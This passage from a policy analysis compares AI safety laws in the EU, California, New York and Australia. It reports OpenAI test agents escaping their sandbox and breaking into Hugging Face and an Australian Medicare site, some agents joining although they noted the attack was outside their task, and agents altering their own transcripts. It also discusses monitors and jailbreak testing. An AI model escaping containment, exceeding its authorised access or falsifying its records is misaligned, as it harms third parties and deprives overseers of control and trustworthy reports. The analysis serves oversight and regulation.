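The Commission can point out that Article 55 expressly covers risks from a model's development, which would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The companies can reply that they need to know which rules govern a test when they start it, and the official's reading would make that depend on how the test ends. This reply is weakened by the fact that OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code, and so undertook to manage systemic risk throughout a model's life, including before release. One of the Code's security measures is to run models in sandboxes so that they cannot escape.

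### Too vague or too burdensome?

Critics who want stricter enforcement think Article 55 relies too much on trusting companies. Uuk summarises an open letter to EU leaders from three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories argue that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs to be able to verify claims such as those about test results. The example of the 2% and 10% limits supports them, because an official, like an American meat inspector, can check whether a company followed its plan but may struggle to show that the plan was too lenient.

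Defenders of the Code can reply that it gives officials more to check than a bare duty to "mitigate". A company must commit to measurable tiers, write down its reasons and report what the model can do without safeguards. If two companies with similar models set limits of 2% and 10%, the AI Office will see both figures and can ask the second to explain the difference. It can also test the second company's model, and a bad result would be better evidence against the company than an argument about the wording of its framework. This is a good reply as long as the office has the staff to run such tests. By December it had not announced any.

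Meta objected to the Code for nearly the opposite reason. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. The workload is heavy. A company that released a new top model every eight weeks would spend half of each cycle on a 20-day evaluation, though it could do other work at the same time. President Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and formal proceedings could increase diplomatic tension, according to Bloomberg.

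The Code does reduce the burden. It lets smaller companies write less detailed reports, exempts models no more dangerous than an assessed one from much of the work, and lets any provider comply in another way. Large developers also have their own reasons to test for misuse and build safeguards, so much of the extra cost comes from documenting the work and letting outsiders check it. Kaplan's complaint about uncertainty is harder to dismiss, since a company can follow every step of the Code and still not know whether the Commission will accept the limit it has set.

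Common limits for the four compulsory risks would partly answer both criticisms. Companies would know what they had to achieve, and officials would no longer have to argue with each one about what is acceptable. But the Commission would first need a reliable way to estimate how many real attacks a 2% success rate in tests would lead to, and nobody has one.

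## Safety frameworks written by the companies: California and New York

California and New York make a company's safety framework legally binding, unlike the EU's Code of Practice. Large developers of frontier models must publish a framework and follow it, and the state attorney general can sue those that don't. Both legislatures first passed bills that also judged developers by how much risk their models posed. California's governor vetoed that state's bill, and New York replaced most of its own with text from California's later law.

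### The duties that lawmakers dropped

The first of these bills, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Before releasing one, a developer would have had to "take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards" against critical harm, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill also prohibited release if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable such harm.

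The duty of reasonable care concerned the developer's efforts, so a careful developer could have complied even if its safeguards later failed. The release ban was an outcome standard, though it set no numerical limit on the risk. A court judging reasonable care would have considered the quality of the developer's written safety protocol, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None of these factors was conclusive, so a developer that fully followed a weak plan could still have broken the law.

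Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that this approach could give the public a false sense of security. He also wanted any such law to rest on empirical analysis of how AI was developing. The message did not mention reasonable care or the release ban. Google, Meta and OpenAI had opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). CBS News reported that Newsom had said earlier that month that the bill could have a "chilling effect on the industry".

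His objection to size thresholds does not explain why he signed SB 53 exactly a year later, since it also starts at 10²⁶ operations and applies most of its duties only to companies with large revenues. SB 53 omits the earlier bill's duty of reasonable care, release ban and annual outside audit. The Legislature wrote in its findings that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but findings impose no duty.

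New York's first Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, archived as AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), contained a similar pair of duties. Developers had to implement appropriate safeguards against an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and they could not deploy a model that would create such a risk. Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage.

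Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 in return for a promise of amendments. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says she had reportedly threatened to veto the act or replace its whole text with California's law, and that its sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, then negotiated a compromise. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, about a week after the original act was due to take effect. They removed the safeguards duty and the deployment ban.

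The Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected to the term "unreasonable risk" in the original act, claiming that it gave the attorney general "extraordinary discretion" to decide what the term meant. This overstates the power, because the attorney general could only have sued, and a court would have decided. But until a court defined the term, a developer would have had no test to apply when choosing whether to release a model.

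### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained or begun training a frontier model and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), concerns only catastrophic risk, so it does not cover a chatbot that encourages one teenager to hurt himself. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

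A large developer must publish a framework describing how it "approaches" ten subjects. Several of them concern mitigations directly:

- the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities
- the mitigations it applies when its assessments find such capabilities
- how it reviews the adequacy of those mitigations before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company
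- its use of third parties to assess the risks and the effectiveness of the mitigations
- how it manages risks from internal use, including a model that gets around oversight

SB 53 sets no threshold, specifies no safeguards and does not require a company to hire a third party. It does require a company to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, and the company can be fined for failing to write or follow it. California's chatbot law, SB 243, clearly penalises only the failure to write one.

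When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card, the safety report that developers already publish with most models, can serve as the transparency report. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any risk assessment for models it uses internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

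Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The definition is narrow. Loss of control over a model, or theft of its weights (the numbers that determine how it works), counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring can count without any injury, but only if this significantly increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. SB 1047 would have covered any autonomous behaviour that no user had requested and that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

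SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. For large developers, this includes statements about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances.

Only the attorney general can seek penalties, up to $1 million per violation. The law has no rule for counting violations, so selling a model for 30 days without a promised safeguard might be one violation or many. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million every 26 minutes. If a promised safeguard would delay a major release by a week, a single fine would probably cost less than the delay. Coglianese and Lazer's condition, that the expected penalty must exceed what the firm loses by carrying out its plan, would then be met only if the court counted many violations,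 and bad publicity may be a greater deterrent than the fine.

### Where New York asks for more

New York's amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* copies most of SB 53, including the definition of catastrophic risk and the ten subjects. The main difference in the framework is that a company must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject.

A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of having facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. It needs the state's agreement to report on internal risks less often than every three months. The amendments cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original level, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

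| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | First RAISE Act | SB 53 | Amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty, first violation | 10% of the cost of training computation | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum penalty, later violations | 30% of that cost | $30 million | $1 million | $3 million |

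SB 1047's penalties based on a percentage of the cost of training computation applied only to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For a model whose training computation cost $500 million, the penalty for a first violation could have been $50 million.

New York will also have a dedicated office in its Department of Financial Services, funded by fees on the developers. The office can issue rules, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. This power may matter more than the words "in detail", because officials could specify what a detailed description of a mitigation must contain. California gave no agency an equivalent power over frameworks.

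### Which promises the state can enforce

A company with a better safeguard can face more legal risk than one with a worse safeguard if it makes a more specific promise. Suppose one company promises in its framework that, before any release, its classifier will block at least 95% of a fixed set of questions about weapons. The classifier blocks 93%, and the company releases the model anyway. The attorney general can prove a violation with the test results and the release date. A second company promises "appropriate safeguards", and its classifier blocks 60%. To win, the state would have to persuade a court that 60% does not meet the standard of "appropriate", a word the company chose.

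SB 1047 addressed this problem by requiring a developer's protocol to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act has such a clause.

Vague promises were common in the frameworks that companies had published by the end of 2025. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded 12 of them against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and who makes the decisions. For each company and criterion, the researchers recorded a score, supporting quotations and their reasoning.

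Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The median for risk treatment, which includes refusal training, filters and monitoring of use, was 21%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54% overall, so companies could have made up much of the shortfall by copying others. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

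Stelling and colleagues looked for paired thresholds, which require a model's safeguards to reach a stated level of effectiveness if the model reaches a stated level of danger. An inspector could check a promise in that form, but companies often promised to develop mitigations later, or qualified major steps such as pausing development with phrases like "may consider". The researchers concluded that the frameworks were more useful for companies' own planning than for helping outsiders hold the companies to account.

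These grades measure documents, so a company with thorough safeguards and a brief framework would score badly. The benchmark came from a paper by some of the same researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit, and meeting it would require a young industry to match the paperwork of much older ones. The frameworks were also written before SB 53 took effect. The finding about vague wording, which is the one that matters for enforcement, depends less on the choice of benchmark.

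Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework commits the company not to release a model it rates "High" for risk until safeguards are in place. But the framework's list of safeguards is not definitive. For example, a trusted access programme, which reserves some capabilities for approved users, is only one potential safeguard. The attorney general could sue if OpenAI released a model rated "High" with no safeguards, but would find it much harder to challenge the safeguards the company chose.

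The ban on misleading statements helps with some vague frameworks. The state could sue the second company in the example if it announced that its safeguards reliably stop weapons requests while its own tests showed that four in ten got through, but it could do little about a company that made modest claims and lived up to them.

The state also has to find out about violations before it can enforce the law. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but must keep the full versions for five years. SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act entitled the attorney general to see an unredacted protocol on request. SB 53 does not, so the attorney general would have to rely on general investigative powers or obtain the document in a lawsuit. Employees may be the best source of evidence. SB 53 prohibits retaliation against staff who work on the risk of critical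 safety incidents and who report violations to the authorities, and it requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within weeks. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it was treating the model as High risk for cybersecurity as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. It was the first OpenAI model to receive that rating.

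The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing a model without special safeguards. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the framework requires these safeguards for models with High cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving their developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do.

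OpenAI did have other safeguards. Its *Cyber Safety* describes training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, and using classifiers to detect suspicious activity and send high-risk traffic to a less capable model. Those measures address misuse by users, but the complaint was about measures against the model misbehaving on its own.

OpenAI replied that its framework required the extra safeguards only when High cybersecurity risk occurs together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It acknowledged that the wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the system card. The model had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests, and the company's internal experts agreed. OpenAI also admitted it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public benchmarks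 for autonomous work, and that the company should have clarified its framework before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, didn't find the wording ambiguous.

OpenAI's reading is defensible as safety policy, because a model that cannot work alone for long has fewer chances to commit sabotage, but it is weaker as a legal defence. SB 53 requires a company to comply with its published framework, and a clarification issued alongside the model is poor evidence of what the framework already meant. If the clarification changed the meaning, it was arguably a modification that OpenAI had to publish and justify. SB 53 excuses misleading statements made in good faith, but not violations of the framework. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, though a framework is not a contract and SB 53 has no rule for interpreting one.

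A fine could also lead other developers to wait for firmer evidence before rating a model as dangerous. OpenAI gave this model the High rating as a precaution, and the dispute over its safeguards arose from that rating.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The dispute resumed in July 2026, after OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face's systems. The models had reportedly operated independently for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argued that such models plainly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. Others thought the models might have reached the framework's highest level, "Critical", at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Johnston agreed, but conceded that the definition left room for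 dispute because it refers to unknown software flaws "of all severity levels". OpenAI did not answer specific questions about the Critical rating, but promised a technical report. Nolan reported this in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026).

Although that article calls the framework a voluntary commitment, only its content is voluntary. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. In February, OpenAI had defended itself by saying it complied with that law.

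### Changing the promise

A company that finds its framework too demanding can rewrite it. Both SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act require it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. No official has to approve the change, and neither law requires the new version to be as protective as the old one. The attorney general can sue if the justification misrepresents the risks, but a candid explanation that competitors are moving faster would probably satisfy the law.

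Anthropic, whose framework had scored highest in the December study, rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The company had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but Semafor reported that under the new version it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. To check whether Anthropic was keeping to the policy, an inspector would then have to establish how far ahead of its rivals the company was, as well as whether its safeguards were adequate.

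The legal effect of such a rewrite depends on whether the company's voluntary policy is also its framework under SB 53. If it is, the company must justify the change. A company that publishes a separate framework for California can argue that SB 53 doesn't cover its voluntary policy. But SB 53 defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so the attorney general could reply that the voluntary policy is also a framework.

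Companies need some freedom to revise their plans as new jailbreaks appear. Stelling and colleagues found that several earlier revisions had weakened commitments without a clear reason, and that outsiders could not easily tell these from sensible updates. Mandatory justifications should make the difference easier to see, but they don't stop companies from weakening their commitments. The researchers also warned that if companies measure their own risk against their competitors', they could all lower their standards together.

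### Trust but verify

The strongest argument for California's approach is that nobody yet knows enough to write better rules. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), explains that governments may entrench policies that don't work if they act early, but leave the public exposed if they wait. Because companies hold much of the relevant expertise, SB 53 relies on them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies verify their claims. Lawmakers can then draw on that evidence when they write later laws. The report discloses that people who worked on it have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and California's Office of Emergency Services.

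The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute gives this argument some support. The Midas Project could compare a published framework with a published system card and identify a possible breach within five days of release. If neither document had existed, the public might never have learned that the safeguards were in question. The dispute also exposed an ambiguous condition, which OpenAI can fix and other companies can avoid.

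The worry about entrenching poor measures applies most to laws that specify mitigations. If a legislature had required a particular kind of filter in 2024, companies might still be maintaining it after attackers had learned to evade it. The worry is much weaker for a duty of reasonable care. SB 1047 would have judged reasonable care partly by comparison with other developers, so the standard would have risen as the industry improved. But it would have been uncertain what the duty required, because a court in 2024 would have had few published frameworks or risk reports to help it decide what a reasonable developer does. Developers now publish these documents under SB 53, so a reasonable-care duty would be easier to apply today than when Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

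So far California has relied more on trusting companies than on checking what they do. SB 53 lets officials receive summaries and incident reports, but it gives them no express power to test a model or inspect a company. It also requires no outside audit, a gap that Illinois's audit duty and California's laws on AI auditors are meant to narrow. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues themselves call for stronger evaluation and fuller incident reporting, and write that SB 53 should not be the last law on the subject. In their view, California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks must be. If the state accepts vague ones, the evidence it gathers will show only whether companies kept easy promises.

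## AI agents that act outside their authorised scope

The framework laws in California and New York mainly concern models that a company has released or uses in its own work. In June and July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into an Australian government website and the model-hosting platform Hugging Face while OpenAI was still training or testing them. Nobody had told them to do either. If a duty to mitigate begins only when a product goes on sale, it may not cover this behaviour.

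### The Hugging Face break-in

In early July OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. Each agent had to exploit a flaw in a target program and retrieve hidden data. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI left off the safeguards it uses for customers and relied on a sandbox to block the agents' access to the internet and to one another. The agents got around both restrictions, as OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, collected login credentials and copied four private code repositories. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release was responsible for most of the attack.

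Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored. Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among these.

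Some agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment but took part anyway, while others declined. A model's ability to recognise a limit is therefore weak evidence that the model will respect it.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In late May an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. According to OpenAI's technical report, a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced it to the same kind of test but advised that the run did not need to be stopped. The agents' activity then disabled an internal service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

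The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's own monitoring triggered an alert three days later, and on 21 July the company announced that its models were the source.

### The Medicare portal

In the earlier, smaller Australian incident, an OpenAI agent tried in June to get into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The site denied it access several times, but the agent got in, reached non-public files and was able to write data to the internal server, according to cash.ch's *Australien nimmt KI-Entwickler stärker in die Pflicht*. As far as investigators know, it took no personal information.

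The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) reported that the model was still in training. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it wrote to a generic email address that staff check once a day. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the direct consequences were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

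### Duties that start too late

Most of the laws in the earlier sections apply to something a company offers to the public, and under the incident rules in California's SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act mentions development, but lawyers dispute whether it covers a test that goes wrong.

SB 53 also requires a company's framework to cover risks from internal use, but the company decides how far that coverage extends. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models regulated by SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, applies its risk process to externally deployed models. It applies that process to internal deployment only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. California's attorney general could argue that the July attack was such a case. OpenAI could reply that testing a research model is not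 deploying it, and that it never promised to cover every internal case.

One remedy would be to require the same safeguards in tests as in products. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it used the instructions and software that surround its models in products. But testers have to remove the filters that block hacking to find out how dangerous a model is. A developer might remove only those filters and keep the instructions to stay within bounds, although this could also lower the model's measured ability.

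A law could instead apply as soon as a capable model gets tools. OpenAI has adopted a similar rule for itself, requiring monitoring of all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. An inspector could check compliance against a list of runs, whether or not OpenAI ever sold the model.

### What OpenAI offered, and who could check it

OpenAI's main measure was better containment. It is moving untrusted code into stronger sandboxes, restricting network access at two separate layers and preventing programs from changing their own network limits. An inspector who tried to reach a forbidden address from inside a sandbox and failed would learn only that the routes she tried are closed. OpenAI had tested and validated the earlier sandbox before agents escaped it through flaws nobody knew about. The inspector would learn more by giving a skilled team, or another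 capable model, several weeks to try to break out.

OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of agents' actions and their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Serious alerts go to staff around the clock. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. An auditor could easily check whether staff follow this rule by comparing the time of each alert with the time of the pause. The auditor should also read the alerts that staff dismissed, because they wrongly dismissed the one on 27 June.

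It is harder to establish whether the monitoring works. OpenAI claims that its current system would have caught the activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but the company ran this test itself, on an incident it had already studied. It also used what it learned from the investigation to improve the monitor it used to review the incident. If the deployed system includes those improvements, the result resembles a Chinese provider's score on questions it has already trained on. A fair test would use incidents that were not used to develop the monitor, and would also report false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flagged one run in 1,000, a test with 50,000 agents would produce 50 false alarms, each with its own half-hour deadline, and tired staff might start dismissing alarms.

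The agents' records may also be unreliable. METR found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. An inspector should therefore rely on logs that the agents cannot write to, and compare them with the transcripts.

OpenAI's third measure was to pause reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. It also held back its largest planned run while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. It restarted the large run on 28 August, two days after publishing its account of the incident, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). An outsider could not confirm such a pause from a data centre's electricity use, because smaller runs and customers' requests would continue. The outsider would need records of which jobs ran on which computers, and a definition of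 the paused work precise enough to check those records against.

Withholding a release is the easiest measure to confirm, because anyone can see whether a model is on sale. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests. Withholding a release protects customers but would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the model that drove it was never going to be released.

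METR did not determine whether any of these measures work. Its staff spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts, mostly from one week in July. OpenAI set the dates, and its planned fixes were outside the scope. METR took no payment, but OpenAI could redact non-public information. METR admits that, while editing, it considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, but it stands by its conclusions. OpenAI twice invited the team back and gave it fuller data.

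OpenAI says its own Safety Advisory Group and a committee of its foundation's board reviewed the fixes. It also consulted outside security firms, including CrowdStrike, on its findings and possible improvements. METR has since called for independent investigations into whether a developer's countermeasures address the causes of an incident, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

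### Australia's planned obligations

Australia responded with plans for a law. In July 2026 the Prime Minister's *AI in Australia's interests* had promised a set of national AI standards, and a consultation paper in September proposed safety conditions for frontier AI training, including incident reporting, as Neely (2026) notes in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*. On 10 November the government announced that the standards would bind every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's account of the government's statement, lists six obligations:

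- maintain security controls at all stages of development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks from its models
- allow independent evaluation of the models
- notify the government of incidents rapidly
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes

The first obligation expressly covers development, which closes the gap that the Medicare incident exposed. It specifies a kind of measure but no particular control. The duties to manage risks and publish a framework let the company decide the content, much as SB 53 does. None of the six obligations requires a specific result, such as a maximum rate at which agents may leave their sandbox. The right to evaluate a model would be the simplest to enforce, since a regulator would know at once if a company refused.

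A new regulator would impose "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would assess the models. The government has not published a draft bill, a start date or a definition precise enough to show which companies the standards would cover. Austrade expects Parliament to legislate the standards early in 2027 (*Australia to develop world-first framework for AI investment*).

Tying the duties to operating in Australia lets the government set requirements for training done abroad, but the duties would not cover a developer with no Australian business whose agent breaks into an Australian website. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a parliamentary committee suggested relying on the international network of AI safety institutes for companies that train abroad. The committee also wants clear deadlines for reporting incidents, and evaluators inside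 the companies with "employee-like access".

The committee recommends barring regulators from using certain information that companies must report as grounds for a penalty, although regulators could still investigate independently. Companies would probably then report sooner than OpenAI did, but a company may escape punishment for a breach if its report is the only evidence. The government also needs to receive the reports promptly, so an inbox that staff open once a day is too slow.

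A separate review by government agencies suggested a criminal offence of "failure to prevent". A company would commit it if a model it developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Tony Burke, the minister for cybersecurity, argued that nobody should be able to claim they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The proposed offence fits AI agents better than ordinary hacking offences do, because those usually require proof that a person intended the intrusion.

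Liability for the proposed offence would depend on a result, and the company could defend itself by showing what it did to prevent that result. The EU's ban on intimate images takes the same approach to general tools. The proposed offence also does not depend on release. In a case like Hugging Face, prosecutors would point to the warning in late May and the decision on 27 June to let the test continue, while the defence would point to the sandbox, the earlier validation and the novelty of the flaws. The court would have to decide whether "reasonable steps" include stopping a test after the first unexplained alert. The government has accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, but under the one on criminal law, agencies need only consider options.

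### The White House Accord and Congress

In the United States the main federal response has been voluntary. On 29 September President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. These are organisational measures, and an outsider could confirm that the auditor and the committee exist. The accord is not legally enforceable, so a company that ignored its auditor's findings would face criticism but no penalty under the accord.

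The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would prohibit companies from deploying advanced AI systems unless they take part in a federal testing programme. The bill requires testing but does not set a score that a system must reach. Because the ban applies to deployment, it would not by itself stop a company from running a dangerous test on a model it never plans to release.

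Lawmakers could cover training more directly by requiring developers to be able to suspend any running system. An inspector could verify this specified mitigation with a drill, by naming a running test and timing how long staff take to stop it. On 19 July, OpenAI responders began stopping the hacking tests about five and a half hours after the first alert. OpenAI is now developing tools to halt tests across the whole company. A drill would show whether staff can stop a run once they decide to, but in this case the decision took much longer.

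### A safety case before training continues

A stricter approach would require an accepted safety case before a frontier training run may continue. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries have long used such cases to decide whether to deploy a system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* applies them to development as well, including training. But a system keeps changing during training, so an argument that was sound early in a run could be wrong later. OpenAI, for example, found that severe unauthorised communication between agents became more common over the course of one run that contributed to its research model.

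Suppose OpenAI had needed a judge to accept its case for continuing that model's training in late May. It might have argued that the sandbox kept agents off the internet, that monitors would detect an escape, and that staff would then stop the run. The first claim was already false, and an internal team had seen evidence that it was. The leaders who handled the security incident in July still did not understand what the agents were doing. A judge who received only a summary from those leaders would probably have accepted the case.

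The judge would therefore need raw evidence: transcripts she selects herself, logs the agents cannot alter, the results of an outside team's attempts to break the sandbox, and every alert, including those staff dismissed. The case should also state what would invalidate it. One confirmed instance of unauthorised internet access would be a sensible condition, because staff could apply it without debating how dangerous the agent was.

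A company's own safety group knows the system best and can decide quickly, but its employer bears the cost of any delay. Independent evaluators have less reason to approve a weak case, but METR had to leave much of its reading to AI agents it called "often-unreliable", even though it covered only one week of events. A government institute could order a halt, which METR cannot, but it would need people able to challenge the developer's engineers. The Australian Computer Society has already asked where the government will find qualified testers for its own plan.

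It would probably work best if evaluators inside the company collected the evidence during the run and a public body decided. Developers would object that expensive computers might sit idle while officials review the evidence. The body could reduce the delay by reviewing the sandbox and monitors before the run, then checking only whether the agreed conditions still hold. It would still have to decide how much risk of an escape is acceptable. If it left that figure to the developer, the safety case would have the same weakness as a company-written framework.

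## Testing whether misuse safeguards hold

Misuse safeguards should stop people from getting a model's help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks. Someone who is refused can reword the request and try again until their patience or money runs out. An inspector therefore needs to find out how much effort it takes to break the safeguards and how dangerous the model would be if someone did.

### With and without the safeguards

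A pre-mitigation test measures what a model can do without its safeguards. Developers often run it on a "helpful-only" version trained to answer every request. A post-mitigation test measures what users can get from the model with its safeguards in place, including users who try to evade them.

Suppose a chatbot, tested with its safeguards on, gives no useful answer to any of 100 questions about nerve agents. It may lack the information, in which case a jailbreak would gain an attacker nothing, or it may have a great deal of information that only its refusals keep from users. This post-mitigation test can't distinguish the two cases. A pre-mitigation test, run with the safeguards off, can distinguish them, but it doesn't show how much of the information reaches users when the safeguards are on.

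*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) compared companies' disclosures for FAR.AI, a non-profit research group. It found that most developers reported either what their models could do with safeguards reduced or removed, or how well the safeguards worked, but not both. OpenAI reported both for its o1 model. Anthropic reported what "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 could do, without defining the term, but did not report tests of the safeguards. Google reported tests of the safeguards for Gemini 1.5, but not what the model could do without them. Meta offered one sentence about Llama 3.1, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation of R1.

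The researchers also ran both kinds of test on four models. They had no access to unprotected versions, so they measured dangerous chemistry knowledge with questions mild enough not to trigger the safeguards. GPT-4o and o1 scored 70–75%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. GPT-4o complied with 50% of them, and the other three models with less than 15%.

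The researchers needed both tests to tell these models apart. GPT-4o was level with o1 on the knowledge test but refused far less often, and o1 was level with Gemini on the refusal test but would have revealed more chemistry if jailbroken. The method is still useful, although all four models are now obsolete and the researchers chose their cut-offs for "high" capability and compliance only as an illustration.

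### What developers disclosed in 2026

Disclosure has improved since then. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 reports that Mythos 5 scored far higher than the older Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks such as developing software exploits. Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 because its classifiers detect cyber requests and pass them to that model. Readers can see from these scores roughly how much capability the classifiers withhold. However, ordinary test tasks aren't disguised the way an attacker's requests would be, so red-teaming is also needed, and the card reports that too.

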